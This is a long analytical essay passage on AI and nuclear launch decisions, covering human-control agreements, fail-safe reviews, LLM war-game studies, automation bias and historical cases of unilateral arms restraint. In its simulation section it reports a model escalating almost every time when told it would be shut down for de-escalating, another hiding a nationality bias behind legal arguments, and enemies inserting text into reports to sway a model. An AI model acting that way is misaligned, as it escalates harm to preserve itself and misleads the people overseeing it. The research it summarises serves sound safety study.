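A state could pass every inspection and still leave the real decision to a machine. In Lin's example of a fully automated chain, a leader who approves the machine's recommendation satisfies the Biden–Xi statement, but he cannot act as a check on the machine because he has no other information.

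Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that they need AI to keep up. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

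The earlier false-alarm calculation, extended with invented rates of human approval, can show how large the difference might be. A machine that fires on warning and lets through 5% of false alarms had about an 11% chance of a wrongful launch per decade. Adding a person who has independent evidence and wrongly approves one in ten of the false alarms that get past the machine lowers the chance to about 1.2%. If the person instead sees only the machine's output and approves 95% of what it recommends, the chance is still 10.8%. Both arrangements would satisfy an agreement that required only human approval.

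#### Independent sensors

A person can be a real check on an AI system only with some evidence that has not passed through it, such as a radar crew's report by telephone. In June 1980, officers caught the error partly because NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route. The American rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack would offer less protection if one program merged their data before anyone saw it.

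#### Minimum decision time

A state could also build a delay into its launch equipment, so that no order to retaliate took effect until a set time after the warning. The Minuteman system already uses a timer of at least thirty minutes when only one crew votes to launch. A thirty-minute delay on all retaliation would roughly match the flight time of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States, so the president would probably know by then whether anything had exploded.

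The state would have to accept losing many of its silo-based missiles in a real attack, which is feasible only if it has submarines or other forces that would survive. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

A physical delay is easier to verify than a software timer. For decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. A missile stored that way can't carry out a nuclear strike until people have fitted the warhead, even if a computer orders a launch, and a rival might detect the preparations.

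#### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every country with nuclear weapons conduct fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and regular checks of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The reviewers work inside the state with access to its secrets, so its systems can be inspected without revealing those secrets to other countries.

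The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. It helped persuade the government to put coded locks on its missile submarines, whose crews could until then physically launch without a code from outside.

A review of AI could cover the weaknesses that a pledge misses. Reviewers could run exercises in which the software recommends a launch based on false data and count how often officers refuse. That would replace the invented 95% with a measured figure, at least for exercises. They could also check whether any evidence reaches the president without passing through AI. Qualified reviewers would be hard to find. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

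A review would do little to reassure rivals, because they would not see its findings. But governments could agree to each hold one every few years and announce when it is finished. Any government could also start without waiting for the others.

### Whether a secure state needs to check its rival

If the payoff argument is right, a state with a secure second-strike capability doesn't need to verify what its rivals are doing before it binds itself, because proof that Russia was cheating would not make an American autonomous weapon any safer. The state would still prefer its rivals to show the same restraint.

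This reply shows that restraint need not depend on mutual agreement, at least for secure states. If the United States made its restraint conditional, Moscow or Beijing could veto a rule that benefits the United States anyway, and the talks of 2026 suggest that an agreement would take a long time. A government might want to keep its restraint as a bargaining chip, but this would give it little leverage if rivals can see that automating would harm the government itself. Binding itself now would not prevent it from negotiating a joint ban later.

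A joint ban would still be worth having, because a rival's autonomous weapon adds to everyone's risk. But the invented figures in the earlier payoff table suggest that the states whose signatures matter most would be the least willing to sign. Two secure states would both gain from holding back, so they could sign a ban and keep it with little inspection. A vulnerable state would have no reason to sign, and if it signed under pressure, it would have a strong reason to cheat. Its compliance would most need verifying, but it would also have the most to fear from inspectors.

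An agreement with a vulnerable state would therefore have to give it something in return, such as limits on the weapons that threaten its missiles and leaders. On those figures, the limits would have to cut its annual risk of nuclear war from 0.50% to about 0.22%, the level it could reach by automating. The secure state's own risk would fall by only 0.02 percentage points if its rival gave up the automated system, so it would probably need other reasons to make such a concession. The United States is now moving the other way with its planned "Golden Dome" missile defence, which could make rivals less confident that their retaliation would get through.

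Verification could still help a secure state in a crisis, even if it doesn't affect whether that state should automate. An attack on an enemy's leaders or command bunkers is much more dangerous if the enemy has a dead hand switched on. A government that trusted an unverified ban might order such an attack, believing that nobody would be left to retaliate.

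## Whether AI would judge a nuclear crisis worse than people do

A ban on automated launch leaves the decision to people, so it would be less attractive if AI judged nuclear crises better than they do. Experiments so far don't show whether AI or people judge better. In simulated crises, large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) have used nuclear weapons in nearly every game or hardly at all, depending on how researchers set up the test. People who work with AI sometimes trust it when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right.

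### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike.

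On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and announced what they intended to do. They then chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. King's College London, where Payne works, gives 95% as the share of games with nuclear threats, but the paper reports the same share for actual use. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

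| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached a strategic threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. Without one, it usually held back, and it lost all four of its games against other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. But a missile warning also sets a deadline, so a model's restraint in an open-ended test is weak evidence of how it would respond to a warning.

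Payne also simulated accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning out one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. In one of those games it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

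Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The models de-escalated only by using less violence. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

Opponents also de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. If two governments relied on advisers like these, the kind of threat Schelling recommended would usually fail.

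### The benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about how far to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

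In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a real nuclear-armed country and could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

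But the models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The team shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models only slightly preferred particular positions, so the shuffling probably explains little of the disagreement. A president with less than ten minutes would probably ask only once and would not know that asking again might have produced a different answer.

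A consistent model isn't necessarily cautious either. Gemini was the most consistent, giving five matching answers on 72% of the escalation prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on the added pressure. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since only some countries' doctrines threaten early nuclear use. Telling a model that the country's survival was at stake, and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, raised the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

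### One model, very different results

Both studies used GPT-5.2, as did a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Touchent gave nine models one decision in the last round of a board game about a fictional resource. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory. The instructions say that the leadership expects to win and do not mention civilians or ethics.

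| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options, no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against an opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same game with a time limit | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, with a launch guaranteed to win | 93% to 100% of runs |

Since the model is the same in every row, most of the difference must come from the design of the tests.

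Incentives are probably the most important part of that design. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. A model that made concessions was therefore likely to lose territory. The benchmark had no score, so a model gained nothing by recommending a strike.

League and Dawson (2026) tested this explanation on a small scale in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* The researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players chose their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, and avoided it again when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal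 of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. League and Dawson ran only a few games of each version, so they treat the result as a reason for a larger experiment.

The choice of options also matters. Payne offered several levels of nuclear use, so a model already fighting could escalate to a limited strike in a small step. The benchmark had a single option for nuclear use and a separate one for nuclear threats, so a model could make a threat without launching a strike. The benchmark also left out common diplomatic moves, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

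Repeated play would have produced a gap even if the models had behaved identically in both studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players about 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

To reach the 95% that Payne found, the chance of nuclear use at each choice would have to be about 9%. This calculation treats the choices as independent, although one side's strike makes the other's more likely. Still, it suggests that repetition could account for about half of the nuclear use in Payne's games. Real crises also involve many decisions, so a test with a single question probably understates the danger.

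In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation: models learn from texts that favour escalation. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. This could explain why the models in the benchmark threatened far more often than they struck, but not why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently from one test to another.

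Earlier simulations also produced mixed results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports that all five models it tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict but rarely used nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI on another set of simulations, reports that nuclear use was usually limited and stalemates were more common than decisive victories.

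### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in Payne's study and the benchmark. Touchent tested some newer models, and their behavior varied widely. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when its side would otherwise lose, but never when the sides were level or its side was ahead. Mistral Large 3 launched every time in all three situations.

Small changes in wording had large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with the same prompt in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt to reason entirely in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

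Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike. A refusal in an ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave inside military software that described the decision differently.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test published on a personal website, covered even newer models. These were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one scenario, an AI manages a crisis for a government after a minor naval incident. All five models de-escalated every time. Fitoussi then told the models, in one added sentence, that parliament would permanently shut the AI down that night if it de-escalated again. Four models still de-escalated in nearly every run, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs. It continued to do so when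 escalating carried a 60% risk of war.

In another of Fitoussi's scenarios, models had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery when the strike would kill as many civilians as it saved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but in none when it played China against the United States. It defended both choices with arguments about the laws of war and never mentioned that the enemy's nationality had made a difference. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

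A dozen runs is a very small sample, and the blog post is not a full study. But the Grok result is too lopsided to be chance, and it suggests that switching to newer models doesn't reliably remove the problem.

### People who rely on machines

Most governments plan to use AI to advise people, so its effect on human judgement may matter more than the quality of its own judgement. People who check a machine's output too little, a mistake called automation bias, can follow wrong advice or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

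An undergraduate's survey experiment put 113 people in a situation like Petrov's, using five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants read 25 warning indicators and had under two minutes to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

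In the fifth crisis the indicators didn't look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. The results were:

- **No AI advice:** 8.8% launched.
- **An AI that had been reliable so far:** 31.4% launched.
- **An AI that had made an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis:** 9.1% launched.

Four good experiences with the AI more than tripled the launch rate, and one bad experience removed the effect. Training that lets officers see their software fail might therefore help a great deal. However, the groups were small, so these rates correspond to about 3, 11 and 4 people, and most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to an adviser.

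Military training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

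| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row adjusts for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and experience with AI. On either measure of automation bias, cadets made less than half as many errors as the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public responded about equally to both descriptions of the adviser.

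The study can't prove that training caused the difference. Cadets choose a military career, unlike most of the public. They also answered in 2025, while the public answered in 2022, before most people had used tools like ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they missed a danger because the machine gave no warning.

These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier false-alarm calculation, though identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from assessing a missile attack. If a person had to approve each launch by the machine that fires on warning, and accepted 31.4% of its mistakes, the chance of a wrongful launch per decade would fall from about 11% to about 3.7%. If the person accepted only 8.3% of its mistakes, as the cadets did, the chance would be about 1%. So even a person with a fairly strong automation bias would be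 a useful check if they had independent evidence, as people in both experiments did.

The cadets' reluctance to accept correct advice would matter less for a country with submarines hidden at sea, because the submarines could still retaliate later if an officer dismissed a real warning. Accepting a false warning may start a nuclear war.

The danger in a real crisis could be greater than in either experiment. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify the blind spots in human thinking and overwhelm leaders with information. An officer might also have worked with the same software for years without seeing it fail. But he would have far more reason to check its output than someone filling in a survey.

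### A fair comparison with people

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to people, so their results can't show that models judge worse than people do. Direct comparisons are limited and mostly old. In the Petrov-style experiment, GPT-3.5 launched more often than people across the five crises. GPT-4 did too, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. According to Jensen and colleagues, models could be more aggressive than national security experts in an earlier US–China war game by Max Lamparth and others, but nuclear weapons were not among the options.

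Human players also sometimes launch nuclear attacks in games, as some groups did in the war games that Schwartz and Horowitz describe. League and Dawson point out that games encourage players to act in ways that real leaders would not. Comparing AI in a game with presidents in real crises would therefore be biased against the AI.

Real leaders have a much better record, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a language model has no equivalent. But he also suggests that the record may owe a lot to luck, because leaders have faced only a few crises in which they might have used these weapons.

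People under pressure also reject machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved the opposite mistake, because people failed to stop a system that was wrong.

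A proper test would give experts and current models the same scenarios, with the same information and time limit, and run each scenario many times. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to their own scenarios. Even then, someone would have to decide which answers were correct, and experts often disagree about that.

### What better judgement would leave unsettled

Such a test would still reveal little about an automated launch system, because the models in these studies play a leader who chooses a strategy. A dead hand only has to recognise an attack and carry out a response that someone chose earlier, and it may not use a language model at all. A model that bargains well could still mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles, and a simple program that never makes threats could reject that false alarm. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear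 decisions, and Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, opposes letting AI make them (*Introducing NDM Bench*, 2026).

The studies are more relevant to AI that advises a president, or to a future system that chooses its own response. Even if such a system had better judgement than people on average, it could still make a rare but disastrous mistake. A perfect record in one set of tests doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but the next version, Sonnet 4.6, launched in 97% of Touchent's English runs when it was losing.

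A real crisis might also be unlike anything in an AI's training texts. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic war games in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, whatever had happened earlier. It seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. People also rely too heavily on familiar history, but officers at different command posts may rely on different examples, while copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake everywhere.

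Deception is another problem. A single added sentence reversed Grok's decision in almost every run, and an instruction about which language to reason in more than doubled Sonnet's launch rate. An enemy who could insert text into the reports a model reads might look for a sentence with a similar effect. Leaders can be deceived too, but an enemy who obtained the model could test thousands of messages on it in advance and send only the one that worked best.

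Even if the machine never made a mistake, it would be unclear who was responsible for a launch. A president who orders a strike has to answer for it to voters, allies and perhaps a court. If a machine launched, the president could say he had only switched it on, the officers could say they had followed procedure, and the engineers could say the software had passed its tests. A law could make the president responsible for whatever the machine did, but he would still not have known what he was approving.

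A state that banned automated launch could still benefit from good machine judgement. An AI system could look for reasons to doubt every warning and present them to the president before he decides. If the system were wrong, the main harm would be a delay, which a country with a secure second-strike capability can tolerate. The president should be able to overrule the system, since an enemy planning a real attack would try to make it classify the attack as a false alarm.

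## Whether rivals answer one-sided restraint

Rivals sometimes answer one-sided restraint, but the answer may take years and isn't always honest. Bidgood and Revill compare three cases: the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 and the nuclear cuts of 1991. Only the 1991 cuts brought a quick response in kind. Two later promises, by Russia on intermediate-range missiles and by the United States on anti-satellite tests, did not win over the most important rivals.

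By the earlier payoff table, a state with a secure second-strike capability needs an answer only to remove the danger from its rivals' machines.

### Small steps, announced in advance

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile powers to reduce tension before they trusted each other. He called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

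1. One state announces a small concession in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing.
2. It carries out the concession on schedule, in a way the other side can see, even if the other side has promised nothing.
3. It keeps making small concessions for a while without a response.
4. If the other side responds, the next concession can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the state resists firmly but does no more than restore the earlier balance.

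The state keeps its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons throughout, so no single step puts it in serious danger. It needs a series of steps because a rival can easily dismiss one concession as a trick.

President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and Khrushchev soon announced an end to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on the partial test ban that summer. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw this as evidence that Osgood's method worked. But test ban talks had been going on for years, the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both sides, and the Soviet Union may have been about to stop making the bombers anyway.

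### Biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defensive measures such as immunisation. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first.

The United States was giving up biological weapons it had little use for. Its tests suggested they could work, but the president's science advisers found them slow to act, unreliable in the field and hard to store. The country already had nuclear weapons for retaliation. It also had reason to discourage other countries from building biological weapons, because the CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed states could acquire them. Nixon was under pressure at home over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and he wanted to look like a peacemaker. He kept the country's chemical weapons, which officials considered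 more useful as a deterrent.

The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological weapons, and a year later the two governments released identical drafts of such a treaty. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Nixon's decision probably helped, but Bidgood and Revill point out that the Soviet Union had other reasons to want better relations with the United States, including its worsening relations with China and the cost of the arms race.

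The United States tried to show that it was keeping its word. It began destroying its stocks in 1971, with wide press coverage, and the Soviet health minister visited a converted facility. But Sergei Rogov, a Russian scholar quoted in the study, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances "regardless of what the US did to 'prove it'".

The Soviet Union then secretly broke the treaty, which had no inspections. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the weapons programme only in 1992.

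Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons helped bring about a treaty, but it did not lead the Soviet Union to restrain itself. This is a worrying precedent for a pledge against automated launch, since launch software would be even easier to hide than a network of laboratories.

### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985

Less than five months after taking power, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August 1985. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. He told Time magazine that he wanted to get arms control "out of the dead end". Soviet documents suggest that he also hoped to slow President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences, some of them based in space.

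Reagan did not join the halt. Gorbachev extended it several times and kept it up for about 19 months, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

American officials had several reasons for their distrust. Khrushchev had begun a test moratorium in 1958 and abruptly ended it three years later. The United States was building new nuclear weapons while Soviet modernisation had slowed, and Reagan said the Soviets had "finished their tests". Gorbachev had also written to Reagan only a day before going public. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected".

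The Americans were just as keen on publicity. Shortly before Gorbachev announced his moratorium, they publicly invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

The two governments later began talks on how to measure each other's tests. They exchanged visits to their test sites in January 1988 and held a joint verification experiment that year. This made it possible to ratify two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject, and they cite scholars who believe Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce Western suspicion. If so, the moratorium worked somewhat as Osgood had hoped, but the result fell far short of the joint halt Gorbachev wanted.

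### The nuclear cuts of 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed within days, but it left President George H. W. Bush worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several new missiles. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but intended to go ahead either way.

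Gorbachev replied eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. He also went further than Bush in some areas, announcing, for example, a one-year halt to nuclear tests. A Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles, which mattered in a collapsing economy. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further cuts in January 1992.

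Together the two countries withdrew thousands of tactical weapons much faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. But they never agreed on inspections, so when American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, nobody could settle the matter by counting warheads. Even now, no treaty limits tactical weapons. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, still considers the cuts "very successful". In *Can arms control survive this dangerous age of war and rearmament*, he suggests that today's nuclear powers try similar parallel pledges, because these would be less difficult than a formal treaty.

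Gorbachev tried nearly the same halt to nuclear testing twice. In 1985 the United States refused to join. After his announcement in 1991, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to halt American tests, and it became law in October 1992. By then the Cold War was over and the United States had nearly finished its nuclear build-up. Those circumstances seem to have mattered more than the offer itself.

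That mutual restraint is now under strain. Russia has said it will resume testing if the United States does, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a report on UN disarmament debates in late 2025.

### Missiles in Europe and satellites in orbit

In February 2019 the United States announced its withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. The next day Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. President Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries about the idea, and in 2020 he offered mutual inspections.

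NATO governments had little reason to trust Russia's promise not to deploy missiles because they believed it had already deployed some. The United States showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. That December, Russia put its new Oreshnik intermediate-range missile on duty in Belarus.

Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. But he acknowledges that Russia may instead have lacked the industrial capacity to build many of these missiles. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a state is holding back or isn't ready.

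After Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in November 2021, the United States pledged in April 2022 to stop destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites. These tests leave debris that can stay in orbit for decades, and the United States relies heavily on satellites. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* says that the Pentagon strongly supported the pledge and that these missiles have limited military use compared with the alternatives.

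The United States gave up little in other ways too by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the country had not stated any intention since the Cold War to field a dedicated weapon of this type. The pledge also allows it to develop such missiles and test them without hitting a satellite.

Many countries quickly joined the anti-satellite (ASAT) test ban. Canada was first, in May 2022, followed by New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The total reached 37 by October 2023, according to Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments*, and 38 by January 2025, counting the United States. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions.

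But Russia, China and India, the other three countries that have destroyed satellites in tests, did not support the moratorium, according to Sooi's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* notes that Russia and China voted against the resolution. Most of the states that joined the moratorium had never carried out such a test.

The political setting has since worsened. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, describes an American turn towards "space superiority" in 2025 and plans for missile interceptors in orbit, which other states could see as anti-satellite weapons. China may have a new anti-satellite missile, according to reports examined in Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). The report also finds that states are using only non-destructive methods, such as jamming, against satellites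 in current wars. That fits the norm but doesn't prove the pledge caused it, since jamming is also cheaper and easier to deny.

### What makes a response more likely

Bidgood and Revill recommend that a state take costly, hard-to-reverse steps, give private notice and offer public proof of compliance. They also advise it to act when both sides are at similar stages of modernising their forces, define clearly what its promise covers, and link the promise to wider negotiations.

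The advice about modernisation fits their cases well. In 1985 the Americans were building new weapons while the Soviets had slowed down, and in 1991 both had nearly finished. But relations between the two countries had also improved greatly by then, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

The evidence is less clear on whether restraint must involve a sacrifice to draw a response. In 1991 the US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program", yet Moscow responded within days. Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing arguably became a greater sacrifice the longer the Americans kept testing, but Washington still refused to match it. It may matter more that a step is hard to reverse. The United States promised in 1991 to destroy many of its weapons,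 while the Soviet Union could resume testing at any time after it began its moratorium in 1985.

Private notice probably mattered less than trust between the leaders. Gorbachev gave Reagan about a day's warning in 1985, whereas Bush gave Gorbachev only a few hours in 1991. But Bush had an American diplomat brief Gorbachev in person and then phoned Gorbachev to discuss the plan, and the two men had known each other for years.

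In another contribution to the study, Tong Zhao suggests that a rival may reject a sensible idea just because of who proposed it, and cites the Russian and Chinese reaction to the satellite pledge. He proposes that countries outside the main rivalry lead such initiatives at the UN and that Washington give up the public credit.

### How a pledge on automated launch compares

The table scores a public promise never to build an autonomous nuclear weapon against these conditions. The scores are judgements based on the cases above, since Bidgood and Revill do not discuss automated launch.

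| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similar stages of modernisation | Poor | Nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and some are enlarging them |
| Real cost | Poor | The state gives up no deployed weapon and no known programme |
| Hard to reverse | Depends on the form | A leader can withdraw a speech in a day, but changing launch equipment takes much longer |
| Visible compliance | Poor | A rival can't see whether software could give the order |
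| Clear scope | Good, if carefully worded | One sentence can require a human order for each strike |
| Private notice | Good | The state can arrange this by itself |
| Trust between leaders | Poor to mixed | The major powers are talking, but they remain deeply suspicious of each other |
| Link to wider talks | Mixed | The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026, but set no timetable |

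The pledge best meets the conditions that a state can satisfy through careful drafting and diplomacy, but it does badly on those that would give a rival real evidence of restraint.

A state that planned to cheat could make such a cheap promise almost as easily as a sincere one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has really given up automated launch. If a sincere state would make the pledge 90% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a state making the pledge is sincere:

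(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 33%

The pledge has raised the rival's confidence by only about three percentage points. Now suppose the state must also modify its missiles in a way that inspectors can see and that would slow any automated launch. If an insincere state would agree to this only 20% of the time, and a sincere one still 90% of the time, the rival's confidence rises to about 66%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the rival should consider what an insincere state would be willing to do.

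Visibility is probably the biggest difference from the earlier cases. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from its seismic waves and track the debris from a shattered satellite, but they might see no such sign if a country broke a promise on automated launch. The State Department called the anti-satellite promise "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

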